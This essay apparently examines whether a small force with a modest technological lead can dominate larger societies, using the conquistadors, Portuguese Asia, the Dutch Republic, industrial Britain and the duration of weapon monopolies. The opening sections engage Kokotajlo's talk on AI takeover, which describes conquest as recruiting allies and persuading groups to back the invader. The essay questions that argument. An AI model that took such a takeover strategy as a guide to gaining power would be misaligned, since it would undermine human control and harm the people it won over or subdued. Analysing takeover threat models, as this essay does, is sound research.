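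The gap in weapons was also far wider than in Asia. Subrahmanyam and Parker describe enemies who fought with wooden clubs and obsidian blades and had never faced steel weapons, handguns or cannon. Gunpowder probably mattered least. De Jesus quotes the historian John Guilmartin's view that the Spanish could probably have overthrown the Incas without it. Steel swords and horses mattered more, since nobody in the Americas had trained to stand against a cavalry charge.

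In his 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo takes these conquests as a reason to think that a small force can take over a large region without an overwhelming technical lead. He was arguing against the idea that a newcomer with few resources would need near-magical weapons to outweigh everyone else combined. By his account, the conquistadors fought mostly with swords, their guns took two minutes to reload, and many of them swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour because it was more comfortable and almost as good.

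Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which an invader persuades people to obey. The invader defeats one rival, recruits allies as a result and uses them against the next. He also has to convince each group that everyone else will end up backing him, which gives it a reason to back him early. Kokotajlo says that native allies made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army. A reader of the talk inferred that, if he is right, once an invader's advantage passes some threshold, the size of his conquests depends less on how big the advantage is than on how many people there are to conquer, since each success supplies troops for the next.

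Historians of Mexico agree about the allies but give them a larger part in the decisions. According to Publishers Weekly's review, Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) treats the war as in many respects a civil war between native peoples. On this reading, the city-state of Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, was using Cortés as much as he was using it. The Spaniards' weapons made them useful allies in a war that native states already had the armies and grievances to fight.

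Restall counts Spanish steel among the causes of the Aztec defeat, along with contagious disease and political rivalries in the Valley of Mexico, according to ICT, a Native American news outlet. He objects to treating weapons as the whole explanation, which he calls "a modern manifestation of the old superiority myth" in a passage that SuperSummary quotes. Some reviewers think he understates the role of weapons. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review in Times Higher Education, accepts what he writes about the steel sword but finds him less convincing when he disputes the general superiority of Spanish arms.

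The events of 1520 support Restall on this point. That summer the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan despite his steel, horses and guns, and killed hundreds of his men in a single night. He took the city a year later with tens of thousands of native troops and a squadron of small warships built for the surrounding lake. A smallpox epidemic, which killed the Aztec ruler Cuitláhuac in the meantime, also helped him.

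### How much disease explains

When Kokotajlo first made the argument in writing, the main objection was disease. His critics held that smallpox, measles and other Old World infections had broken these societies, and that technology and strategy mattered much less. He replied that disease did not help Albuquerque in Asia. He also argued that even a 90 per cent loss of population would not change the conclusion much, because a force that can conquer a region originally 10,000 times its size after such a loss can still conquer one 1,000 times its size without it.

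That reply assumes that a society's strength is proportional to its population. A society that has lost nine people in ten may have lost far more than nine-tenths of its strength, because nobody is left to give orders, collect taxes or feed an army. If it has only a thousandth of its former strength, its conquest is weak evidence of how a small force would do against a healthy opponent.

The timing somewhat supports Kokotajlo's argument. Mexico's population fell by something like 90 per cent, but over about a century, and most of the deaths came after the conquest. Smallpox also killed Cortés's allies. In the short run, the epidemics probably did most harm by killing rulers. Many historians think an epidemic killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac in the 1520s and set off the civil war between his sons Huáscar and Atahualpa, which had only just ended when Pizarro arrived. In the longer run,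 depopulation made it much easier for a few thousand settlers to hold what they had taken.

Spain and Portugal offer a nearly controlled comparison. The two neighbours had similar weapons and sent out expeditions of similar size in the same decades, but Spain overthrew two empires while Portugal captured a string of ports. Subrahmanyam and Parker attribute the difference to the opponents. They argue that even a slight military advantage was decisive against a technologically isolated society, but that 168 men could never have brought down the Mughal empire. The comparison shows that weapons alone were not enough to overthrow an empire, but it cannot separate their effect from that of smallpox, because isolation had also left the peoples of the Americas without immunity.

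Albuquerque is therefore a weak third example for Kokotajlo, who credits him with defeating the Ottoman Empire in several naval battles. The fleet at Diu belonged to the Mamluks, and Albuquerque's predecessor, Francisco de Almeida, defeated it. Kokotajlo also chose his examples from successful conquests. When asked about conquistadors who failed, he mentioned perhaps a dozen parties that wandered the Americas and starved. The Spanish needed almost twenty years to subdue most of Yucatán, which had no single emperor to capture, and the last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697.

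Sharman's article *Myths of military revolution* (2018) disputes the theory that Europeans conquered abroad before industrialization with methods they had developed by fighting one another at home, such as massed musketeers firing in volleys. He finds that their expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas did not use these methods, and attributes European expansion to local allies and deference to powerful rulers. De Jesus thinks this goes a little too far, since Albuquerque, Castro and a later viceroy all used drilled European infantry. But these campaigns were occasional, and he attributes most Portuguese victories to a mixture of ships, diplomacy and knowledge of the terrain.

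### The Dutch Republic

The Dutch Republic had under two million people for most of the seventeenth century, when France had around twenty million. It still became the leading commercial power in Europe, and several inventions helped. In the 1590s Dutch builders developed the fluyt, a cheap cargo ship that needed a smaller crew than rival ships. Wind-powered sawmills cut its timber far faster than men with handsaws could. Amsterdam had an exchange bank from 1609, and the province of Holland could borrow at lower interest than the kings of France or Spain.

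Cheap shipping brought trade, the trade brought tax revenue and savings, and the savings paid for warships and mercenaries. The republic won its independence from Spain in 1648 after eighty years of intermittent war. Its East India Company took Malacca from the Portuguese in 1641 and later took Cochin and the coast of Ceylon, usually in alliance with a local ruler. De Jesus cites work by André Murteira that links the Portuguese defeat to Portugal's inability to reinforce its Asian fleet while it was also losing to the Dutch in the Atlantic. So in Asia, one small state was largely replacing another. The company deferred to larger states, and in Japan it traded from a tiny artificial island on terms that the shogun's officials set.

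Larger neighbours began to challenge the Dutch Republic within a few years of its independence. In 1651 the English Parliament barred Dutch ships from carrying other countries' goods to England, and England fought three naval wars against the republic between 1652 and 1674. In 1672 Louis XIV of France invaded by land while the English attacked by sea. The Dutch stopped the French army by opening the dykes to flood their own countryside, which saved the province of Holland but not the provinces to the east.

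The Dutch Republic once helped decide who ruled a bigger country. In 1688 its leading soldier and statesman, William of Orange, landed in England with around 15,000 men and became king. He succeeded because English politicians had invited him, he was married to the king's daughter, and much of the English army deserted to his side. Better weapons had little to do with it. England soon became the senior partner in the alliance, while the wars against France left the Dutch heavily in debt. Once the republic's neighbours had decent finances and navies of their own, no Dutch invention offset the difference in population.

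### Industrial Britain

Britain is the best example of a small state dominating much larger ones through technology. By Maddison's estimates, it had 1.4 per cent of the world's people and about 3 per cent of its output in 1700. By 1870 it had 2.5 per cent of the people and 9 per cent of the output. Its share of world manufacturing grew far more, from about 2 per cent in 1750 to 23 per cent in 1880, according to the economic historian Paul Bairoch. By 1900 Britain ruled roughly a quarter of the world's population.

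A large part of that empire predated steam power. In 1757 an East India Company army of about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey after the company had conspired with his commander, Mir Jafar. Bengal's taxes then paid for further wars, and by the 1790s the company had more revenue than any other power in India. It used the money to hire Indian soldiers, who outnumbered British soldiers in British India by about five to one before the rebellion of 1857. The Mughal empire had been breaking up for decades before Plassey, and its successor states fought one another as readily as they fought the British.

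China was a much harder test because it was a single state with around 400 million people, about fifteen times as many as Britain. In the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, Britain had weapons that Chinese forces could not counter effectively. The best known was the *Nemesis*, an experimental steamer built by John Laird, which Royal Museums Greenwich describes as the first fully iron warship. On 7 January 1841 it attacked Chinese war junks in a shallow bay near the mouth of the Pearl River, where larger British ships could not follow. A period account on The Victorian Web records that its first rocket blew up one of the largest junks with everyone aboard. Crews in boats from the *Nemesis* and other warships then set fire to the junks until 11 had exploded.

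The *Nemesis* was the product of a whole economy, though its success looks a lot like one invention beating a much larger country. It combined steam and sail with an iron hull designed for shallow water, and it needed a captain who understood engines. According to the Victorian Web, that captain, William Hall, had studied steam at Glasgow and travelled on steamers across the Irish Sea and on American rivers. The ship also depended on ironworks, engine builders and coal mines, as well as bases and troops in India. A Chinese governor who captured it intact could not have built another, or kept its engines running for long. For the same reason, Britain's attempt to keep its machinery secret by law mattered less than the general skill of its workshops.

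The First Opium War gave Britain Hong Kong, an indemnity, access for its merchants to five ports and, soon afterwards, a limit on the duties that China could charge. Saylor Academy's *The First Opium War* recounts that Chinese governments did not end most of the resulting "unequal treaties" until the Second World War, and that Hong Kong remained British until 1997. Control over another state's trade is part of hegemony, so Britain had gained some hegemony over a country many times its size, even though that country's government was still united.

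After the First Opium War, the Qing dynasty still governed China, and Britain needed a second war, with France as an ally, to get further concessions. By then the Qing were also fighting the Taiping rebellion, one of the deadliest civil wars in history. Britain also had to share access to Chinese trade with the United States and France, which obtained similar trading rights in 1844 although neither had fought in the first war.

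Britain's power was much weaker against countries that were also industrialising. In 1864, close to the height of its manufacturing lead, Britain wanted to stop Prussia and Austria from taking two duchies from Denmark. Although it had the strongest navy in the world, its army was small and no other power would join it, so it let Denmark lose. Britain had beaten Napoleon fifty years earlier only as part of a coalition.

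Sharman's case against European superiority concerns the centuries before the Industrial Revolution, and even he accepts that industry changed things. Britain's record fits that division fairly well, since the East India Company took Bengal through money and betrayal, while the navy later opened China's ports with iron steamships. But Britain's industrial lead took more than a century to build and consisted of thousands of improvements across mining, metals, textiles and transport. Britain also had a much larger population than today's small states. Israel now accounts for roughly 0.5 per cent of world output. To reach Britain's 1870 share of 9 per cent, its economy would have to grow nearly twentyfold while every other economy stood still.

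## How long have technological monopolies lasted?

Foreign manufacturers copied Britain's best-known machines within a few decades at most, yet Britain led the world in industry for much of the nineteenth century. A lead can outlast a technological monopoly because a rival with its first working copy may still be far behind. The monopoly matters more to a small state, which has no large economy to keep it ahead once others have the technology.

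The table lists six monopolies. Each begins when the holder starts using the technology regularly and ends when a rival does the same, except for Greek fire, whose end nobody can date exactly.

| Technology and holder | Start | End | Length | How it ended | What the holder gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek fire, Byzantine Empire | 670s | By 1204 | Up to 530 years | Its use died out | Survival of Constantinople in two Arab sieges |
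| Water-powered cotton spinning, Britain | 1771 | 1784 | 13 years | A German merchant copied the mill | A head start in an industry it led for over a century |
| Needle gun, Prussia | 1841 | 1866 | 25 years | France adopted the Chassepot | Help in beating Denmark and Austria |
| All-big-gun battleship, Britain | 1906 | 1909 | 3 years | Germany built its own | A short lead in a naval race |
| Atomic bomb, United States | 1945 | 1949 | 4 years | The Soviet Union tested one | A counterweight to larger Soviet armies |
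| Stealth aircraft, United States | 1983 | 2017 | 34 years | China put the J-20 into service | Air attacks on weaker states with few losses |

The six cases in the table are famous and have fairly clear dates. They cover war on land, at sea and in the air, and one civilian industry. They are a poor sample of inventions in general because historians remember the weapons that mattered, so the table leaves out weapons that rivals copied at once, that failed in battle or that nobody else wanted. The average length of these monopolies would therefore not predict how long the next one will last. The table also cannot show that a monopoly caused its holder's gains, since all the holders were already great powers. Prussia, the weakest great power of its day, came closest to being a small state.

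### Greek fire

Greek fire was a burning liquid that Byzantine sailors sprayed at enemy ships through a tube called a siphon. According to the chronicler Theophanes, a refugee from Syria named Kallinikos brought it to Constantinople in the 670s, when Arab fleets were threatening the city. The Byzantines used it against those fleets and again in the siege of 717–18.

The historian Alex Roland, in *Secrecy, Technology, and War* (1992), treats Greek fire as a system that required the recipe, the apparatus that heated and pressurized the liquid, the siphon, suitable ships and trained crews. The Byzantines divided this knowledge so that each technician knew only one part. When the Bulgars captured 36 siphons and a stock of the liquid in the early ninth century, they apparently could not use them. In the tenth century, the emperor Constantine VII advised his son to tell any foreigner who asked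 for the weapon that an angel had revealed it for Christians alone.

Such secrecy may also have led the Byzantines to lose the weapon. No account of the crusaders' attacks on Constantinople in 1203 and 1204 describes the defenders using it. They may have forgotten the recipe, or lost access to the regions that supplied the ingredients. The figure of 530 years is an upper limit, because Arab fleets had incendiary weapons by the ninth century and nobody knows how similar those were to the Byzantine one.

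Greek fire had a short range and worked best in calm seas, so it was much more useful for defending a harbour than for conquering a coast. The Byzantines still lost north Africa, southern Italy and much of Anatolia while they had it.

### The needle gun

Prussia's monopoly on the needle gun owed more to its rivals' lack of interest than to secrecy. The Prussian army adopted this breech-loading rifle in 1841 under the misleading name "light percussion rifle". A soldier could load it lying down and fire about five shots a minute, while an Austrian with a muzzle-loader usually had to stand to load and fired about two. Prussian troops used it openly against revolutionaries in 1848 and 1849. But gas leaked from the breech, and many foreign officers thought soldiers with a fast-firing rifle would waste their ammunition. Norway adopted a different breech-loader in 1842, but no other great power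 gave one to its whole infantry.

Prussia's victory over Austria at Königgrätz on 3 July 1866 led France to adopt the Chassepot rifle by the end of August. Its designer had already been working on it for years. It had a better seal than Prussia's needle gun and roughly twice the effective range. By 1870 French infantry had a much better rifle than the Prussians.

Prussia and its German allies still won the war of 1870–71, with better artillery, larger numbers and faster mobilisation. Prussia had consolidated since defeating Austria in 1866. It entered that earlier war with about 19 million people against the Austrian empire's roughly 35 million. Afterwards it annexed Hanover and several smaller states, led a confederation of some 30 million people, and bound the south German states to it by military treaties. The needle gun was only one reason for the victory of 1866, since Prussia also had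 good railways and staff work, and its ally Italy tied down an Austrian army. But this is the clearest case of consolidation in the table.

A long monopoly also does not necessarily mean that the technology was hard to copy. France ignored the needle gun for 25 years, then answered it in two months. *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017), a thesis by a US Air Force officer, cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz for the general rule that innovations spread after a major demonstration. A small state that had revealed its weapon to threaten others probably could not count on them to ignore it for 25 years.

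### Cotton mills and battleships

Britain tried to preserve its lead in textiles by law. Parliament restricted the emigration of skilled workers from 1718 and the export of textile machinery from 1774. Richard Arkwright had opened his water-powered spinning mill at Cromford, in Derbyshire, in 1771. By 1784 the merchant Johann Gottfried Brügelmann had a copy, also called Cromford, running near Düsseldorf. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English mill, sailed to America in 1789 without drawings, and by the end of 1790 he was spinning cotton with Arkwright's methods in Rhode Island.

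Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on machinery exports in 1843. By then, foreigners had been building the machines for decades, but cotton goods still made up around half of British exports. An emigrant like Slater could build one mill from memory without being able to reproduce Lancashire's workshops.

Battleships gave Britain a much shorter monopoly. HMS *Dreadnought*, which entered service in December 1906, had a main battery of big guns, all the same size. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) credit it with the firepower of two or three older battleships. According to *Lessons of the Dreadnought* (2006), Britain built it in secret and with unprecedented speed, partly to show Germany that it could outbuild the German navy.

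Germany was poorly prepared to respond. Its naval yards had known about the all-big-gun idea since 1903 but went on drawing obsolete designs until late 1905. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the naval programme, feared that costlier ships would break up the political coalition that paid for his fleet, and he obstructed research on turbines. Germany nevertheless had its first all-big-gun ship in service by October 1909, and its other equipment soon caught up. By 1910–11, German firms without foreign partners were making modern turbines. Six inches of Krupp armour gave about the same protection as eight inches of an earlier British type. At the battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German shells hit.

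*Dreadnought* also made Britain's own older battleships obsolete, and Britain had more of them than anyone else. Military Strategy Magazine calls this a "Dreadnought effect", in which a new weapon does the most harm to the existing forces of the state that introduces it. Britain stayed ahead of Germany until 1914 by paying for more ships. A small state has less old equipment to lose, but it could not afford to win an arms race like that.

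### Stealth aircraft

Stealth gave the United States the longest modern monopoly in the table. A stealth aircraft reflects very little energy back to the radar. According to Brow, designers long thought this was not worth attempting because the distance at which a radar can detect an aircraft varies with the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects. Halving the cross-section shortens that distance by only about a sixth. Cutting the distance from 100 miles to 10 requires a cross-section 10,000 times smaller.

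In 1974, engineers at Lockheed began working on an aircraft made of flat, angled surfaces, using a computer program to calculate how it would reflect radar. The result was the F-117, which entered service in 1983. In 1991, F-117s bombed Baghdad with precision-guided weapons, and the Iraqis did not shoot down any of the aircraft.

Many countries acquired precision-guided weapons while the United States was still the only country with stealth aircraft. In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), the political scientist Robert Farley wrote that China seemed to have mastered precision weapons better than stealth.

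Brow compares stealth with early-warning radar and the atomic bomb, and warns that an advantage over a terrorist group or a poor country lasts longer than one over a near-equal. The United States developed stealth to get past Soviet air defences, but after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, American pilots mostly used it against Iraq, Serbia and other countries that could not have built such an aircraft. For much of the 34 years, no rich rival was making an all-out effort to copy it.

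### Two races with imported guns

A ruler can also gain an advantage with weapons that other people invented, by getting hold of them before his neighbours do. Two Polynesian leaders did so within a few decades of each other, with very different results.

Kamehameha was one of several chiefs fighting over the island of Hawaii when an allied chief seized a small American schooner, the *Fair American*, in 1790. Kamehameha acquired its cannon and kept two foreign sailors, Isaac Davis and John Young, to train his gunners. That year his army used a cannon to help rout the forces of Maui in the Īao valley. Any monopoly he had was brief, because in 1791 his canoes fought a fleet from Maui and Kauai that also had guns and foreign gunners.

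Kamehameha's rivals then wasted their chance to catch up. Kahekili, who ruled Maui and Oahu, died in 1794, and his brother and son went to war with each other. The son, Kalanikupule, won. He then seized two British trading ships at Honolulu, but their crews recaptured them and, by the usual account, delivered his weapons to Kamehameha. In 1795 Kamehameha conquered Maui, Molokai and Oahu. Kauai's ruler submitted by negotiation in 1810. To prevent revolts, Kamehameha gave his chiefs lands scattered over different districts and kept the most powerful chiefs near him. The kingdom he founded lasted until 1893.

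Hongi Hika was a leader of the Ngāpuhi, a group of Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand. He learned that a few muskets were not enough in 1807 or 1808, when the neighbouring Ngāti Whātua ambushed a Ngāpuhi force that had some muskets and killed two of his brothers. In 1820 he visited England and met George IV. On the way home, he stopped in Sydney and traded many of the gifts he had received for several hundred muskets. Between 1821 and 1823 he attacked tribes around present-day Auckland, on the Thames coast, in the Waikato and at Rotorua, and won battle after battle against opponents with few or no guns.

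The tribes Hongi had attacked soon bought muskets, often paying traders in flax. He was shot in 1827 and died the next year. By the early 1830s most tribes had guns, and Ngāpuhi expeditions against Tauranga achieved little. Hongi's lead lasted between five and ten years, at least as long as Kamehameha needed to take every major Hawaiian island except Kauai.

Hongi did not use the time to build a state. His warriors took captives home to grow food and prepare flax to trade for more guns, but they seldom stayed to occupy the land. Historians generally describe his campaigns as revenge for earlier defeats, so permanent conquest may never have been his aim. It would also have been harder than in Hawaii, where chiefs already governed whole islands through officials who collected tribute, and a conqueror could take over the system. Māori tribes, like the Maya of Yucatán, had no central government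 for him to capture. The two cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most, but they do show that a monopoly of a given length can lead to a kingdom in one place and gain very little in another.

### Why some inventions spread faster

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, the best-known explanation, predicts that a military innovation will spread more slowly the more money and organisational change it requires. The money needed includes the price of each unit and depends on whether the underlying technology is commercial or purely military. Organisationally, an innovation is hard to adopt if it alters what an armed force sees as its main task or threatens the status of an elite such as fighter pilots.

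Cheap innovations that require little reorganisation should spread fastest, as muskets did in New Zealand. Nuclear weapons are expensive, but Brow notes that a state can operate them outside its normal military structure, so money and technology are the main obstacles. Aircraft carriers are expensive and also require a navy to reorganise. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz writes that the British navy invented the carrier in 1918 but at first used its planes mainly to spot targets for battleships. The Japanese and American navies used carriers as mobile airfields and overtook the British.

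Early-warning radar followed a similar course in Brow's account. The first designs were German, but Britain gained more from radar in 1940 because it had built radar into its air defences. Critics of the theory include Gilli and Gilli (2015), whose *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* continued a dispute with him over whether the theory explains the spread of suicide bombing. They had stressed tactical incentives for that spread.

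On Horowitz's theory, a small state's best hope is an innovation that costs little but requires major reorganisation, because small armed forces may reorganise faster than large ones. If a weapon is cheap and requires little reorganisation, the state's rivals can buy more of it.

In *Systemic Effects of Military Innovation and Diffusion* (1999), Emily Goldman and Richard Andres considered how the spread of military innovations affects the whole system of states. An innovation will change the ranking of the major powers if only some of them can adopt it, but may leave the ranking largely unchanged if it reaches them all at about the same time. Goldman and Andres expected computers and software to spread more quickly than industrial-age weapons, because states can exploit them without much capital or a huge industrial base.

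*Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) disputes this for general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and depend on advances in other technologies. These technologies affect armed forces slowly and in many areas at once. Electricity changed communications, fortifications, transport and the control of weapons, and it also raised the output of weapons factories. An armed force can exploit these changes only if it can draw on engineers, firms and power supplies in the civilian economy.

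The paper's main comparison is between Britain and Russia. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its weak electrical industry kept it from making full use of electricity. By the paper's calculation, Russia did not match Britain's 1910 electricity output per person until 1930. Yet Russia kept pace with Britain in submarines, a narrower technology, so general military backwardness probably doesn't explain why it lagged in using electricity.

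If Ding and Dafoe are right, being the first to use a general-purpose technology gives a state little advantage by itself. A small state with an excellent civilian industry might exploit the technology well, and a large state with a poor industry might fall behind for decades. But a large state with an equally good industry would get the same benefits on a much larger scale.

### Has copying become harder?

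Andrea Gilli of the NATO Defense College and Mauro Gilli of ETH Zurich offer the strongest case that monopolies now last longer. They argue that weapons have become so complex that a rival can steal the plans and still fail to make the weapon. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. Each component may interfere with others, so the number of possible faults grows faster than the number of parts.

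Gilli and Gilli think copying is cheaper than inventing only if the copier has the laboratories, factories and skilled people to use what it learns, and if the inventor's knowledge can spread to others. Both conditions were easier to meet before the First World War, when car makers could switch to aircraft engines within a year and inventors could often write down what they knew. Building a modern fighter takes equipment and skills that civilian firms don't have. On one stealth aircraft, three screws sticking out less than an eighth of an inch were enough to spoil its low visibility to radar.

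Much of the knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people learn it by experience and cannot fully write it down. Thousands of people may each hold a small piece. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, but more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so one defector could reveal only a fraction of what the F-35's engineers knew. Even the United States lost such knowledge about Fogbank, the code name for a material in its nuclear warheads. When it tried to make the material again, it had few records and most of the experts had left. It needed ten years and more than $90 million to succeed.

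Japan is a useful comparison because it copied foreign weapons at both the beginning and the end of the twentieth century. In 1905 its navy relied mostly on British-built warships, but by 1912–13 it was commissioning battleships that were faster and larger than Britain's. At the end of the century, when Japan was a leader in high technology and had worked with American arms makers for decades, it built the F-2 fighter based on the American F-16. The F-2 was no better than the F-16C and cost at least twice as much. Japan was under less pressure in the second case, since it could buy American aircraft, but it did not lack money or civilian skill.

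Soviet submarine builders ran into a similar obstacle. A spy ring told them about quiet American propellers, but their milling machines were not accurate enough to make such propellers. The Soviet Union got around this in the early 1980s, when a Japanese firm and a Norwegian one broke Western export rules to sell it more accurate machines and the controls for them. Soviet submarines did become quieter, though analysts dispute how much the purchase contributed.

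Gilli and Gilli's main test compares Germany's response to *Dreadnought* with China's attempt to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. China had advantages that Germany had lacked. Its hackers obtained some 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters, and it acquired an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia. It also spent about 22 billion dollars on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015. But when China's J-20 entered service in 2017, it had weaker engines than the F-22 and was easier to detect from the sides and rear. Each J-20 cost an estimated 100 to 120 million dollars, compared with about 143 million for an F-22.

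Farley objected to comparing *Dreadnought* with stealth. *Dreadnought* combined existing technologies, and Japan and the United States had thought of the all-big-gun ship before Britain built one. Stealth came from new research, so he considered precision weapons a better modern parallel. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that China also lagged in engines and aerospace software. This answers part of the objection, but it does not show that rivals are slow to copy every new weapon.

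Germany and China also started from different positions, which must explain some of the difference in speed. Germany in 1906 had some of the world's best steel, chemical and electrical firms, whereas China in the 1990s was a poor country whose aircraft industry had experience only with Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Gilli and Gilli point out that China's economy grew by about 3,000 per cent during the period they studied, against 88 per cent for Germany's, but China's growth began from a very low base, so it doesn't show that China started as the leader's equal.

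### China since 2019

Events since the article appeared have weakened its account of China's difficulties, and perhaps also its forecast that China would not catch up any time soon. In 2018 three of the four J-20s at China's main air show flew with Russian engines, but by 2021 China was showing the aircraft with Chinese ones. By the mid-2020s outside observers estimated that there were more than 200 J-20s, which exceeds the number of F-22s the United States built. China unveiled a second stealth fighter, the J-35, in 2024, and at the end of that year two new tailless combat aircraft appeared over Chinese cities.

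*Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), by the American research organisation MITRE, quotes a 2021 Pentagon report that placed China "at, or near, the frontier" of many advanced technologies. MITRE attributes most of China's current military capabilities to the country's strategy of absorbing foreign technology, but lists the difficulty of copying advanced technology among that strategy's limits. The paper therefore gives some support to both sides of the dispute.

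The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities* goes further, claiming that China has caught up with the West or even surpassed it, and quotes a Pakistani officer on his air force's kills. American officials said that Pakistan's Chinese-made J-10 fighters shot down at least one French-built Rafale in the fighting with India in May 2025. That is evidence that Chinese aircraft, missiles and radars work well together, but the J-10 is not a stealth aircraft. No J-20 has fought an F-22, so nobody outside the two air forces can say with much confidence how large the remaining gap is.

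The dates still support the claim that copying has slowed down. Germany needed about three years to build a rival to *Dreadnought*. China needed 12 years after the F-22 entered service to field a rival, and longer to equip it with reliable Chinese engines. Gilli and Gilli claimed only that China could not catch up in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost, not that it was destined to fail. China spent a great deal of time and money and built an industry that now designs new aircraft as well as copying old ones.

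A complex weapon might therefore give its inventor a lead of a decade or more, which is longer than Kamehameha needed. But the same complexity makes the weapon hard for a small state to build. A country of six or ten million people would struggle to put 6,000 specialised engineers to work on one aircraft.

Cheaper weapons are easier for such a country to make, and much easier for others to copy. In another paper, *Imitation, innovation, disruption*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) say that imitation has become harder "especially for naval and aerial platforms", so simpler equipment can still spread quickly. They nevertheless underestimated small drones. Mauro Gilli told The Diplomat that the debate on drone warfare had almost completely faded away (Gady, 2019, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military Superiority*). Within a few years, Russia and Ukraine were each making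 small drones by the million, many with commercial parts, and copying each other's improvements within months.

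## How have weaker sides answered weapons they could not copy?

Armies that could neither make nor buy a rival's weapon have found ways to make it less useful. Some learned to hide from it, some built a cheaper weapon that threatened it, and others stopped fighting open battles. But countermeasures take time to find, and in several colonial wars of the late nineteenth century the weaker side lost its independence before it found one.

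### Omdurman and Adwa

The most lopsided of these defeats took place outside Omdurman, then the capital of Sudan, on 2 September 1898. About 50,000 followers of Sudan's ruler, the Khalifa, attacked an army of about 26,000 under the British general Herbert Kitchener, two-thirds of them Egyptian or Sudanese. The Khalifa's men charged across open ground in daylight against machine guns, modern artillery and river gunboats. About 11,000 of them died, most of them hundreds of metres from Kitchener's lines, while Kitchener lost fewer than 50 men.

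The Khalifa's commanders had discussed attacking at night, when Kitchener's gunners could not have seen as far, but the Khalifa decided against it. Digging in might not have helped, since Kitchener had stormed the trenches of another Sudanese army at the Atbara river five months earlier. British-led troops killed the Khalifa in 1899, and Britain ran Sudan, nominally together with Egypt, until 1956. People who believe in decisive weapons can fairly point out that one morning's fighting led to half a century of control.

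Italy had failed in Ethiopia two years earlier. Emperor Menelik II had spent more than a decade acquiring modern rifles from French, Russian and Italian suppliers. Italy had sent him thousands while it hoped to make him a client ruler. At Adwa, on 1 March 1896, he had about 100,000 men, most of them with rifles, and some modern artillery. The Italian army of under 18,000 advanced through mountains at night in separate columns. The columns lost touch with one another, and the Ethiopians beat them one at a time. About 6,000 soldiers on the Italian side died, many of them African, and Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October.

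Menelik had closed most of the gap in weapons by buying arms, so his larger army gave him an advantage again. This required foreign sellers, tax revenue and a government that could assemble a huge army. It did not make Ethiopia permanently safe. In 1935 Italy returned with aircraft, tanks and mustard gas, which Ethiopia could not match, and took the Ethiopian capital in seven months.

### Dispersal and cover

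European armies soon faced the same firepower themselves. Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2006) that by 1914 moving masses of soldiers in the open was suicidal, and that by 1918 the best armies had worked out what he calls the modern system. Soldiers spread out and use cover and concealment. Small groups move on their own initiative while others fire to keep the enemy's heads down, and infantry, artillery and tanks protect one another. Commanders defend in depth and hold reserves behind the front, so an attacker who breaks through one line meets another.

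In Biddle's view, later inventions have mostly increased the distance at which an exposed soldier or vehicle is likely to be hit, and have done much less against targets the enemy cannot find. One of his main cases is Operation Goodwood in July 1944, when British forces in Normandy attacked with more than a thousand tanks after some 2,000 aircraft had bombed the German positions. Theories based only on numbers and technology would predict a breakthrough, but the Germans had arranged their defences in a deep belt and stopped the British after about seven miles. Dispersal only delayed an Allied breakthrough, however. American forces broke out further west a week later, and Germany had few reserves left to stop them.

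### The Gulf War of 1991

In 1991 a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait with so few losses that many analysts thought new weapons had fundamentally changed warfare. According to Biddle's article *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the coalition lost 240 of its 795,000 troops, fewer than one in 3,000. That was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in its 1967 victory and less than a twentieth of Germany's in Poland and France in 1939–40. Most published forecasts of coalition losses were more than ten times too high.

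Precision air strikes don't fully explain the result, although the usual explanation was that they had destroyed Iraq's army, or its will to fight, before the ground attack began. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and the divisions known to have fought back still had at least 600, more than the whole German army in Normandy, which had fewer than 500 in July 1944. Better tanks don't fully explain the result either. The US Marines fought mainly with a 1960s tank that had no thermal sight to detect objects by their heat, yet they lost fewer tanks than the US Army did with its new M1A1. At the Army's training centre in the Californian desert, American units with M1A1s almost always lost mock battles against a skilled opposing force with simulated Soviet-built tanks.

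Poor Iraqi soldiering cannot be the whole explanation, because earlier attackers had lost far more men against opponents who were about as unskilled. Biddle concluded that advanced technology and Iraqi errors multiplied each other's effects. He studied the battle of 73 Easting, in which American cavalry attacked a brigade of Iraq's elite Republican Guard in a sandstorm. The Iraqis had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles were visible from thousands of metres away and barely slowed a tank shell. Iraqi outposts sent no warning. After weeks of air raids, many crews ran to shelters when the shooting started, leaving their tanks empty as the Americans arrived. The Americans destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire.

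Researchers then rebuilt the battle in a computer simulation and changed one or two conditions at a time. The American force had 68 armoured vehicles.

| American advantages | Iraqi errors | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Poor positions | About 2 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | No warning | 5 |
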